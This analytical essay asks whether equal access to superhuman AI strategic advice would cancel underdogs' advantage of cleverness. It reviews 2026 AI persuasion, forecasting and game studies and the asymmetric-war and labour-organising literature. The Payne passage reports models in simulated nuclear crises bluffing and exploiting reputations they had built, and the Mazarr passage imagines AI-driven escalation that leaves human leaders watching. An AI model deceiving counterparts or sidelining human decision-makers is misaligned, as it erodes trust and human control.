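# Does equal access to superhuman strategic advice erase the underdog's advantage of cleverness?

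## What the question asks and what an AI adviser changes

The weaker side in a contest sometimes wins by making better decisions. It picks ground where the stronger side's money and arms count for little, or adapts its methods faster than a large organisation can respond. AI systems that give strategic advice could change this, because the stronger side can consult them too.

Suppose a small opposition movement faces an entrenched government. The movement has four thousand volunteers, a little money and no television station, while the government has the police, the courts, the state payroll and the national broadcaster. The organisers must decide whether to march in the capital, call a strike at the port or run candidates in local elections. The ministers must decide whether to arrest them, buy off the dockers or wait. Both groups now rely on human judgement, and ministers sometimes get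 it badly wrong. If both sides could consult the same AI adviser, one better at strategy than any human, the organisers could ask where the government is weakest. The ministers could ask that too, and then ask what a well-advised movement would do next.

The movement is the *underdog* (also "weak actor" or "challenger"), the side with far fewer material resources, meaning people, money, arms and offices. The government is the *strong actor*. *Strategy* is the choice of what to fight over, where, when and by what means, such as picking the port over the capital. *Tactics* are the ways of carrying out that choice, such as where the pickets stand and what the leaflet says. *Resources* are whatever a side can use for either.

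A side's *strategic edge* is the part of its chance of winning that comes from choosing better than its opponent, not from having more resources. Suppose the movement would win one time in ten if both sides chose equally well. If its organisers outthink the ministers and win three times in ten, their edge is 20 percentage points. If they choose worse than the ministers and win one time in twenty, their edge is minus 5 percentage points.

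*Symmetric advice* means that both sides can consult advisers of equal quality. Two arguments reach opposite conclusions about its effect. According to the *erasure argument*, a side has a strategic edge only while it chooses better than the other, and equal advisers close that gap. The sides then differ only in resources, which the underdog lacks by definition. The *constraint argument* starts from the underdog's *binding constraint*, the shortage whose relief would improve its results most. If that shortage is good strategy, equal advice helps the underdog more than it helps a strong actor that already has plenty of strategists.

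Equal advice could hurt some movements and help others. If it erased every difference in judgement, a clever movement's chance of winning would fall from three in ten to one in ten, while a clumsy one's would rise from one in twenty to one in ten. The effect on underdogs overall therefore depends largely on which kind of movement is typical, and famous victories are a poor guide to that. The one-in-ten figure may also change, since the balance between two superbly advised sides could differ from the balance between two mediocre ones.

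### What "symmetric" can mean

Equal access means both sides can reach the adviser at a price they can pay. This is already doubtful for commercial AI forecasting. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. He expects AI systems to crowd small investors out of prediction markets. A government could also block the service inside its borders or read the movement's queries.

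Two sides using the same AI model can still get advice of quite different value. A ministry can pay for a thousand runs of the model and give it police reports, while the organisers may know things about the dockers that no ministry file contains.

Equality could also mean that both sides are equally able to use the answers. *Uptake* is the share of good advice that a side acts on. If the adviser recommends a month-long strike, the movement needs a strike fund and members who will hold out. If it recommends that the ministers release prisoners, they may refuse because they fear their own party more than the movement. Symmetric advice requires equal access and equal quality, but not equal uptake.

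### Why the answer matters

For dissidents and other challengers, the question is partly about where to put limited effort. If the constraint argument is right, giving every small movement a good adviser would help a lot. If the erasure argument is right, governments using the same advisers would cancel the benefit, and challengers should put their effort into gaining members, money and allies.

The question also bears on the fear that AI will concentrate power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a group with a very large lead in AI using superhuman strategy and persuasion to get others to cede power. It also says that wide consumer access to ever smarter models could even out differences between people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that concentration might not be a worry if AI let everyone do far more. She doesn't expect that to happen,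 because she thinks rich people will have better access and more computing power. If the erasure argument holds, even equal access is a problem, because the weak could lose one of the few advantages they had.

### How good AI advice is in late 2026

Researchers have tested AI on parts of a strategist's job, and the strongest evidence is on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points.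 In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most of the AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been through a coaching programme. In that programme, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They had no AI helping them during the new conversations, so the programme tested learning from a better persuader and offers little evidence about live advice.

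The effects also faded. Among people the team surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If a movement and a government had the same persuader, reach might therefore matter more than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to messages tends to vary far more than their persuasiveness, which disadvantages the side without a broadcaster. But they think cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. They also suggest that the firms that build the systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when all users have equal access. Neither the erasure nor the constraint argument covers this possibility.

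Forecasting is closer to what an adviser does. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition for humans and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One cup is weak evidence, since a season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. But July results from a standing benchmark, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, put several AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

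The organisers in the example, though, need a conditional forecast of what will happen *if* they call the strike. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and thought top superforecasters were still ahead.

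Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about causes. Suppose strikes mostly break out when a government is already close to collapse. Then "if there is a strike, the government will probably fall" can be true even if the strike does nothing to bring the government down. To separate causation from correlation, the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and watch what follows. Real conflicts can't be replayed this way, so causal advice about them would be hard to verify even if it were superhuman.

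Unlike forecasting tests, games include an opponent who reacts. For years, specialised systems have found moves that experienced people avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses Diplodocus, which Meta built in 2022 for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Diplodocus often gave up areas that human players would consider vital and pushed into positions that were easier to defend.

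General-purpose models are the likelier advisers, and their skill is more uneven. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models current in February 2026 against one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of secret roles, bluffing and accusation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first at chess and in the top tier at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. The scores mainly rank models against each other, so they can't establish superhuman play. They also complicate the idea of "equal quality", because two advisers that are equally good on average could be badly mismatched in a particular contest.

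Long games expose other weaknesses. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGA* that language-model agents in a Civilization-style game allocate resources poorly, favour urgent events and fail to improve from one game to the next. Some of these weaknesses look fixable, since an agent they designed to plan by domain and learn across games did better in its fifth game than in its first on all four maps.

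Simulated crises come closer to political conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models chose what to announce and, separately, what to do. They bluffed, built reputations for reliability and then exploited them. How well they played depended heavily on the setting. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of eight with a deadline. These are small numbers, and Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

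In those games, no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing. This should worry an underdog in particular. Strong actors can often refuse every concession, but an underdog may need to retreat to survive, and an adviser that never proposed this would serve it badly. It is unknown whether the same models would advise a human client the way they played for themselves, and the games had no human players for comparison.

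Michael Mazarr's *AI as Strategist* (2026) is the work closest in subject to the symmetric case. He considers a future in which AI models guide national strategy and mostly play against other models. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios and had them react to one another's moves. He came away expecting such contests to involve dozens of moves a day, to draw even models aware of escalation risks into spirals towards conflict, and to reduce human leaders to watching. He calls the evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because it rests on a few models and a small number of queries. It is best read as a source of hypotheses.

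Two of those hypotheses concern uptake. If an adviser suggests dozens of moves a day, a movement that decides by members' vote can't act on most of them, and neither can a ministry that needs five signatures. Mazarr also warns of "cognitive surrender", in which people let the machine judge for them. That would raise uptake of both good and bad advice.

The adviser in the original question goes well beyond this. It chooses better than any human across a whole campaign, including when the choices depend entirely on predicting what each option would lead to. The results of 2026 make it reasonable to prepare for such an adviser, but they come from short conversations, questions with clear answers and games with fixed rules.

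### Where indirect evidence can come from

Nobody has observed a contest in which both sides had superhuman advisers, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Scholars of wars between unequal powers have counted how often the weaker side won and compared the approaches each side took. But human commanders chose those approaches, with blind spots that a superhuman adviser is supposed to remove. Research on protest movements and labour disputes shows more closely how people with little money come up with a strategy, though it consists mostly of case studies, and researchers tend to pick striking cases.

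Sport and chess come nearest to symmetric advice because both sides already have good analysis. However, their rules fix the available moves and often limit the gap in resources, so a weak player has less room to change the contest. Law offers comparisons between people with and without expert help, in a setting where a judge decides and neither side can overpower the other.

Trials of current AI advice, including trials with businesses, can measure its effects by assigning it at random. But the advisers in these trials are far less capable than the superhuman one in the question, and a trial that advises one firm but not its competitors can't show what happens when they all get the same advice.

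## How often strategy has beaten superior strength

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, which is more than its size would suggest. If most of those wins came from better strategy, underdogs could lose a lot once both sides have the same adviser. They have less to lose if most wins came from other causes, such as foreign weapons or a stronger will to fight.

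### Mack: the weaker side has more at stake

An older explanation treats strategy as secondary. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asked how nationalist movements in Algeria, Indochina, Cyprus and elsewhere had achieved their aims against industrial powers after the Second World War. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there but still lost to the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese nationalist guerrillas.

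Mack starts from the fact that France was occupying the insurgents' country and they couldn't invade France. An imbalance like this makes a war "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the big power. A government fighting a limited war can't mobilise everything it has, because people at home don't believe the country's survival is at stake, and the war has to compete with the government's other priorities. Opposition grows as the costs mount, and eventually the government pulls out with most of its strength unused. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, in 1968, the American troops there were less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population.

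On this account, the weaker side can win the war despite losing the fighting. French forces destroyed the Algerian rebels' network in Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative, yet France gave up within four years. Mack thinks the army's use of torture in Algiers helped turn French people against the war, but he gives more weight to the war's burden on the French themselves.

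The common summary that the weak win because they care more is roughly right, but Mack also says that insurgents must first refuse to fight on the enemy's terms, since colonial armies had quickly crushed the forces that met them head-on. Strategy keeps the weaker side in the war long enough for the difference in stakes to matter. Equal advice wouldn't remove that difference. An AI adviser might warn a government that its voters will tire of a war before the insurgents do, but those voters would still have less at stake.

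### Arreguín-Toft: the two approaches have to differ

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in an article also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, argues that the combination of the two sides' strategies predicts the winner better than their stakes do. He doubts that strong countries care as little about such wars as Mack supposes. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 because its leaders believed that the sea route to India, and therefore the empire, depended on the Cape. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility. He also objects that Mack can't explain why some unequal wars end quickly while others drag on, or why the weaker side has won more often over time.

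His own theory sorts strategies into four types, two for each side. A strong attacker can choose *direct attack*, which means capturing or destroying the enemy's armed forces, or what he calls *barbarism*, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians. A weak defender can choose *direct defence*, using its own forces to stop the attacker's, or *guerrilla warfare*, which wears the attacker down while avoiding pitched battles. The two direct strategies target the enemy's capacity to fight, while barbarism and guerrilla warfare, which he classes as indirect, mostly target the enemy's will.

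The strong actor should win both kinds of *same-approach* contest. If both sides fight directly, it should win fast because nothing blocks its greater power. It should also win if it uses barbarism against guerrillas, because barbarism destroys the civilian support they depend on for food, information and recruits.

Arreguín-Toft expects the weak actor to win *opposite-approach* contests. Guerrillas can avoid a direct attack for years, while the attacker's firepower kills civilians and drives more people to resist. When the other side defends itself conventionally, bombing its civilians tends to strengthen the resolve it is meant to break.

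Approach affects outcome through the length of the war. Leaders who expected and promised an easy win must either escalate or look incompetent when the war drags on. Domestic opposition then builds, as Mack described. So Arreguín-Toft keeps Mack's mechanism but limits it to wars that last longer than the strong actor expected.

Vietnam was Mack's best case, and Arreguín-Toft retells it as four overlapping contests. The United States bombed the North for more than three years but failed to end its support for the war in the South. American forces won nearly all the pitched battles against regular units. Search-and-destroy missions against the guerrillas failed, and the accompanying shelling and air strikes turned villagers against the Americans. But the Phoenix programme, which targeted the guerrillas' leaders and which he codes as barbarism, badly damaged their organisation. By his account,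 the United States had beaten the North militarily by 1969, but by then the American public had waited too long for the quick victory it had been led to expect.

### How he tested it

The data come mainly from the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset on wars, and cover the years 1800 to 1998. To measure power, Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was at least five times the weaker side's figure. The gap before halving was therefore at least ten to one.

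In the Vietnam War, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops in 1965, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying each country's population by its troops, halving the American result, and dividing it by the North Vietnamese one gives a ratio of about 50 to 1.

He read the history of each war and coded what each side did. He coded strong actors as using barbarism only if they systematically targeted civilians, used illegal weapons, or kept accepting civilian deaths from bombing after damage reports had cast serious doubt on whether the campaign was working. He coded weak actors as using guerrilla warfare if they tried to inflict losses by force while avoiding pitched battles.

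He then had to reduce each war to a single code. In 134 wars, one pairing of strategies held throughout, so he used that pairing. In 29 others the pairing changed, and he used the last one. Another 10 had several pairings at once, and he averaged them. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong actor. This favors the weak side, but it may be fair in strategic terms, since guerrillas often need only to avoid defeat.

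Strong actors won 76% of the same-approach wars, while weak actors won 63% of the opposite-approach ones. If approach and outcome were unrelated, a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, as the theory implies, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 for same-approach wars. When Arreguín-Toft counted each pairing within a war separately, the contrast grew: weak actors won 23% of same-approach pairings and 78% of opposite-approach ones. He says that these are correlations, and he relies on historical case studies for the causal claim.

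### What the numbers add up to

The 63% is easy to misread because opposite-approach wars were rare. Arreguín-Toft gives their share in each half-century as 5.9% of 34 wars, 10.1% of 69, 16.1% of 31 and 22.2% of 36. The remaining figures here are calculated from his and are not results he reports. Those shares come to 2, 7, 5 and 8 wars, so only 22 of 170 were opposite-approach. The weaker side won 63% of these, about 14, and 24% of the other 148, about 36. Roughly seven in ten of its wins therefore came without the mismatch in approach that is supposed to explain them.

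A count of the wars listed in his appendix gives almost the same result. The weak side won 14 of the 22 opposite-approach wars and 35 of the 147 same-approach wars. The 63% is also imprecise because there were so few opposite-approach wars. A standard 95% interval around 14 out of 22 runs from about 43% to 80%.

Some of the best-known guerrilla victories aren't among those 14. The appendix lists Algeria's war of independence, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Vietnam as same-approach, although a footnote in the same article gives Vietnam's code as opposite-approach. Moving one war between categories wouldn't change the overall pattern, but the inconsistency shows how much judgement goes into assigning a single code to a long war.

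The trend over time allows a second check. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. If the weaker side's chances of winning had stayed at 24% in same-approach wars and 63% in opposite-approach ones, that shift would have raised its overall win rate from about 26% (0.941 × 24% + 0.059 × 63%) to about 33% (0.778 × 24% + 0.222 × 63%). The book's actual figures rise from about 12% to 51%.

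| Period | Opposite-approach share | Weak-side wins if only the mix had changed (arithmetic) | Weak-side wins in the book | Weak-side wins in same-approach wars (count from the appendix) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 26% | 11.8% | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 28% | 20.5% | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 30% | 34.9% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 1950 to late 1990s | 22.2% | 33% | 51.2% | 12 of 30 (40%) |

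The growing share of mismatched wars predicts a rise of about 6 percentage points in the weaker side's win rate, but the actual rise was about 39. The book's figures include wars whose strategies Arreguín-Toft couldn't code. Leaving those out changes little, as the weaker side still goes from 4 wins in 32 wars to 19 in 38.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to changes after 1945, when the great powers built armies for fast mechanised warfare while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China. This fits the rising share of opposite-approach wars, and the weaker side did win seven of the eight that began after 1950. It doesn't fit the last column of the table, where the weaker side's chances in same-approach wars rose from 7% to 40%, a level they had already reached in the period before 1950. According to his theory, nothing protects the weaker side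 from the stronger side's power in those wars.

Part of the reason may be how weakness is measured. Britain and France won the Second Opium War against China in 1860, and the appendix records that war as a win for the weaker side. Multiplying population by soldiers must have made China the strong actor and two industrial empires the underdogs. Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel's in 1967, also appear as same-approach wins for the weaker side. Those winners had better training, organisation or equipment, which a headcount does not measure. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges in the book that his measure leaves out technology but considers the resulting distortions marginal. The distortions matter more here because these victories provide little evidence about whether people short of money and arms can win by thinking better.

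### Foreign help, nationalism and war aims

Jeffrey Record, an American military analyst, argues in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that outside help accompanies insurgent success more consistently than will or strategy does. In an earlier test of a similar claim, Arreguín-Toft found that weak actors with no outside support were still three times as likely to win in opposite-approach contests as in same-approach ones. This is good evidence that the mismatch in approach isn't just a stand-in for foreign aid, but it doesn't show how many wins depended on aid, which is the subject of Record's argument.

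Aid and strategy are also hard to separate. A guerrilla army needs somewhere safe to retreat to, and a friendly neighbour's territory is often the best place. Whether the neighbour helps may depend on geography, or on its own quarrel with the strong actor. But rebels can also win a patron through skilful diplomacy, in which case the aid is partly a result of their strategy. An AI adviser could help with the diplomacy, but it couldn't create a neighbour with a reason to help.

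Nationalism is another possible explanation, and Mack gives it a large role. A foreign occupier gives rival local groups a common enemy, so people who would otherwise quarrel can sustain a long war together. Arreguín-Toft traces North Vietnam's resolve to nationalism and to anger at American bombing. He rejects Mack's idea that the resolve came from being the weaker side, but his account still relies heavily on determination. The spread of nationalism could also help explain why weak actors did better in the twentieth century whether or not the two sides used different approaches. Arreguín-Toft lists it as a rival explanation but reports no statistical test of it.

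The political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) that the relative importance of military strength and resolve depends on what the stronger side is trying to achieve. An army can seize territory by force alone, but making a government change its policy requires that government to give in, so its willingness to suffer counts for much more. Strong states are more likely to underestimate what it will take to win when they seek this kind of policy change.

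Her results, as summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, show that major-power interventions with aims that "brute force" could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main political aim.

This resembles Arreguín-Toft's pattern, in which the strong win quick wars and often lose slow ones, but the explanation is different. Weak actors may win long wars because the strong wanted something that force couldn't get, and opposite approaches may simply be common in such wars. Comparing wars with similar aims but different approaches would help settle which explanation is right, but neither set of published results includes that comparison.

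Sullivan found that the most powerful nations failed to achieve their objectives in 39% of their military operations since the Second World War, according to the University of Georgia's *Power play*. This is below the 51% that Arreguín-Toft's book gives for wins by the weaker side after 1950. The figures probably differ because Sullivan looked only at whether the most powerful states achieved their aims, while Arreguín-Toft included any war with a large enough gap in strength and counted draws as losses for the stronger side.

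Sullivan's account also suggests that good advice could lead to fewer underdog victories even without changing the outcome of any battle. Governments lose some of these wars because they misjudge what victory will take. A well-advised government might not start those wars, or might settle for an aim that its army can achieve. The weaker side might well be better off for not having had to fight them.

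### Do weak actors really choose their approach?

Souva (2007), in a review titled *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, admires the book but points out that armies don't pick strategies at random. Terrain, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all affect the choice, and may also affect who wins. Rebels with mountains, a porous border and a loyal population can fight as guerrillas, and they would have decent prospects partly because of those advantages. If so, the 63% applies to groups that were in a position to use an opposite approach, and we can't infer from it how well other groups would have done by copying them.

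Arreguín-Toft concedes much of this. He says that guerrilla warfare needs a sanctuary and a supportive population, and that armies can't easily swap one kind of training and equipment for another. But he also gives examples of people who had the means and still declined. For example, after its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France had sanctuary and popular support and considered a guerrilla war, but it surrendered when it was about to lose Paris. Guerrilla warfare leaves homes, farms and cities in enemy hands, and many people won't accept that even if it improves their odds. This is a problem of uptake, which a better adviser might not solve.

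Souva also thinks *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2005) dismisses rival explanations too quickly. According to the publisher's description, the book's result holds "independent of regime type and weapons technology". Souva argues that a proper test of regime type would look at the governments on both sides, which the book doesn't do. The book also measures the spread of weapons by whether the weaker side got outside assistance, although weak actors could buy modern guns on the open market. European arms firms sold to countries all over the world, including some that their own governments disliked.

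Any count of winners also depends on when each war's outcome is judged. The same publisher's page cites the American war in Afghanistan in 2002, a victory within a few months, as a case that the theory explains. But the Taliban, whom the United States had driven from power, retook the country in 2021. Arreguín-Toft left that war out of his trend figures because it was too recent.

Souva also complains that the book combines the four pairings into two categories and reports results only for those, so a reader can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed or how often barbarism worked. Disi Pavlic (2017), in *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, shows why this might matter, using a war from well before Arreguín-Toft's period. The Mapuche, who lived in what is now southern Chile, fought the Spanish from 1536 and kept their independence until 1883. Diseases brought by the Spanish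 may have killed as many as 80% of the Mapuche.

At first the Mapuche sent large armies into open battle, partly because their customs ritualised war and prized individual bravery. The Spanish defeated those armies, killed and enslaved civilians, and settled on Mapuche land. In Arreguín-Toft's scheme this was barbarism against direct defence, an opposite-approach contest that the weaker side should have won.

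Then the Mapuche changed how they fought. They learned to use horses, attacked in small groups one after another, and got into forts by hiding under haystacks. They also scattered their fields among remote valleys and replaced maize with wheat, which they could harvest sooner. In 1598 about 150 of them found the Spanish governor and his captains asleep at Curalaba, with no sentry posted, and killed the governor. In the uprising that followed, Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile and eventually accepted a frontier. The Mapuche used guerrilla warfare and the Spanish used barbarism, which made this a same-approach contest that the stronger side should have won.

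So the Mapuche lost and then won, both times contrary to the theory. This is only one war, and it could be coded differently, since Disi Pavlic admits that both sides often used direct and indirect methods at the same time. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism hurts the side that uses it because voters and foreign governments object. Disi Pavlic suggests that sixteenth-century Spain had little to fear from either, which would explain why the early period doesn't fit. The case is still a problem for the merged categories, but much less of one for the general idea that strategy matters, since the Mapuche did far better after changing theirs.

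### Does brutality work?

The combined figures also hide a disagreement about whether strong actors can beat guerrillas by attacking civilians. If such attacks reliably work, the weak may lose even after choosing the approach that suits them best. If the attacks usually fail, the weak can keep fighting indirectly whatever the strong actor does.

Arreguín-Toft thinks brutality against civilians works militarily. Britain won the South African War after responding to Boer guerrilla tactics by putting civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. But he thinks brutality backfires when the strong actor wants lasting political control, and he cites Algeria as proof. Mack reads Algeria much the same way. Souva notes that Robert Pape's work on air power suggests brutality almost always fails, and he would have liked to see what Arreguín-Toft's data show on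 this point. Disi Pavlic argues that brutality blurs the line between fighters and everyone else, so the attacker ends up at war with a whole society. He thinks this happened to Spain.

The appendix partly answers Souva. The Algerian and Afghan rebels fought as guerrillas, so their wars can only count as same-approach if Arreguín-Toft judged that France and the Soviet Union were using barbarism. Both countries lost. He cites Russia's war against the Murids of the Caucasus, which ended in 1859, as an example of barbarism working, but he also lists it in a footnote among the wars that ended through conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties and shared power. Moral objections aside, the evidence that brutality works is therefore weaker than the theory requires, and a strong actor with a superb adviser might do better to offer an amnesty.

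### How much of the record is cleverness?

If opposite approaches do cause weak-side wins, and the weaker side deserves the credit every time, the mismatch in approach accounts for seven to nine extra wins. The weaker side won 14 of the 22 opposite-approach wars. It would have won about 5 of them at the average rate for same-approach wars, or between 6 and 7 at the same-approach rate for each half-century. The weaker side won 49 of the 169 wars that the appendix codes fully, so the extra wins are between 15% and 18% of its wins and about 5% of all the wars.

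This estimate overstates the weaker side's contribution in some cases, because some of the mismatches came from favourable terrain or foreign sanctuary, and others from the strong actor's own choice of a losing approach, which it often stuck with. The estimate also omits some clever wins. A weak actor can win a conventional war through surprise, good timing or bringing in a powerful ally, and all such wins are among the 35 that the theory doesn't explain. Nobody has sorted those 35 by cause. One in six is therefore a rough figure for what the *choice of approach* might have contributed, and good strategy as a whole could have contributed a good deal more.

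The typical underdog in this record, though, was not a clever one. In 147 of the 169 wars the weaker side ended up in a same-approach contest, and it lost three-quarters of those. Some of the losers may have been badly advised. Mack quotes the historian Edward Katzenbach's remark that colonial armies succeeded because their opponents "saw fit to die, with glory, with honor, en masse, and in vain". Such forces might have gained a great deal from advice to avoid open battle. Souva finds it puzzling that weak states so often fail to adopt their best strategy, since they should find it easier than big states to change course.

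Other losers may have had no better option. A side without mountains, friendly neighbours or civilians willing to bear reprisals can't fight a long guerrilla war, and the best advice might have been to negotiate early. The dataset records only what each side did, so it can't show how many losers were in that position. Arreguín-Toft suspects that similar dynamics apply to trade wars and labour disputes, where a wrong choice is less often fatal and the loser can sometimes try again, but he counted only armed conflicts.

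## What the underdog's cleverness consists of

A side that outthinks a stronger opponent has usually done several things well. It knew which moves were available, such as a strike, a boycott or a lawsuit. It worked out what the opponent needed and feared. It may have invented a move the opponent had never seen. And it carried out the plan with the people it had. An AI adviser might supply only some of these abilities, so its value to an underdog would depend on which ones the underdog lacked.

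A labour dispute in California's vineyards involved all four. Three organisations tried to unionise the same workers at the same time, and the poorest one succeeded. In *Why David Sometimes Wins*, Marshall Ganz (2009) compares the organisations' choices and asks where the winner's better strategy came from.

### The grape strike and the boycott

Since 1900, organisers had tried and failed to build a lasting union of Californian farm workers. Growers needed many workers at harvest time and kept wages down by recruiting poor new immigrants with few political rights. Three times between 1901 and 1951, a labour shortage gave the workers some bargaining power, and their strikes often won short-term gains. But each time, a wartime mobilisation gave the growers enough political support to suppress the organisers and bring in more immigrants.

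By the early 1960s the *bracero* programme, which supplied growers with workers from Mexico, was losing political support. Three groups were competing to organise 250,000 farm workers. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, started first. The Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, followed two years later and already represented 50,000 people in California's canneries, packing houses and food plants. The National Farm Workers Association, led by Cesar Chavez, entered in 1962 as a small community association with uncertain funding.

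In 1965, 800 Filipino grape workers, backed by the AFL-CIO's farm worker committee, went on strike for $1.40 an hour. A week later the association brought 2,000 Mexican workers out on strike too. Its leaders then widened the dispute by using civil disobedience, asking churches and students for help, and calling for a national boycott of Schenley Industries. Schenley employed only 300 farm workers, on 4,000 acres of grapes, but it was also a national liquor distributor, so shoppers far from the vineyards could hurt it by not buying its products.

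On March 17, 1966, 52 strikers aged 17 to 63 set out from Delano to walk 300 miles to the state capitol in Sacramento. The march began the day after Senator Robert Kennedy came to Delano for hearings on migrant labour. It was also a Lenten pilgrimage, with banners of Our Lady of Guadalupe and a man carrying a six-foot cross. Television showed a line of helmeted police blocking the marchers' way, which recalled the civil rights march at Selma a year earlier. More than 1,000 people welcomed the marchers to Fresno.

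On April 3, with a week of the march left, Schenley's lawyer called Chavez. The company didn't want the march to end in a national rally against it. After three days of negotiation, the company signed the first real union contract in the history of Californian farm labour, which improved wages, hours and conditions and recognised the association. A crowd of 10,000 met the marchers at the capitol on Easter Sunday, April 10.

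That contract covered roughly one in 800 of the industry's workers. The next target, the DiGiorgio Fruit Corporation, had defeated three organising attempts in the 1930s and 1940s and now fought the association alongside the Teamsters. Even so, within a year the association had won the first union representation election in Californian agriculture, absorbed the AFL-CIO's group and driven the Teamsters from the fields. An international grape boycott brought the whole table-grape industry under contract in July 1970. By 1977 the union, now called the United Farm Workers, had more than 100 contracts, more than 50,000 paying members and a state law that guaranteed farm workers' bargaining rights.

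None of the association's individual moves was new. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had boycotted their city's buses in 1955, and pilgrimages are far older. The leaders saw that Schenley depended on shoppers, and they combined these old moves in a new way, with a protest march that was also an act of worship and advertised a boycott along its route. Carrying out the plan took more than three weeks of walking for some, and seven months of picket lines, arrests and uncertain income for the strikers as a whole.

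### Why the poorest organisation chose best

The comparison helps Ganz set aside several popular explanations. The end of the bracero programme and the rise of the civil rights movement created an opportunity, but all three groups had it. The association's religious and civil rights message appealed to workers and the public more than ordinary union talk did, but that doesn't explain why its rivals didn't think of it. The boycott raises the same question, since the richer unions were well established in the cities where people bought the grapes, and their members helped distribute them. Federal law barred these unions from secondary boycotts, which put pressure on firms that do business with the employer, but they could have asked consumers to stop buying grapes.

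He also rejects the idea that Chavez's charisma explains the result. He says charisma can attract followers and get them to try harder, but few of the many groups with charismatic leaders become lasting movements. This argument is weaker than the one about opportunity. All three groups faced the same political conditions, but only one had Chavez, so the comparison can't separate his personal influence from the association's other distinctive features.

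Ganz's own explanation is *strategic capacity*, a leadership team's ability to devise good strategy. It has three elements.

Ganz puts *motivation* first because he thinks people who badly want to win look harder for a way to do it. His model is the biblical David, who commits to fighting Goliath before he knows how. Ganz cites psychological research linking motivation to concentration, persistence and risk-taking, and he thinks the association's leaders were more deeply committed than the union officials they competed with.

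The leaders also need *salient knowledge*, or skills and information relevant to the problem. The association's leaders had ties to farm workers, churches, students and unions and could quickly find out how each would react, while their rivals mainly knew the union world.

*Learning practices* are a team's habits of reflecting on results and noticing when an old method doesn't fit a new problem. David, for example, tries on the king's armour, finds he can't use it and goes back to his sling. Ganz says the association's leaders realised they needed a new way to organise farm workers, which their rivals mostly failed to see.

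These elements depend partly on how an organisation is run and funded. Ganz favours regular, open meetings with the authority to make decisions, and leaders who answer to the people they organise. He also thinks a group that lives on members' dues has to come up with plans its members will support, while leaders with outside grants can repeat their mistakes for as long as the bills get paid.

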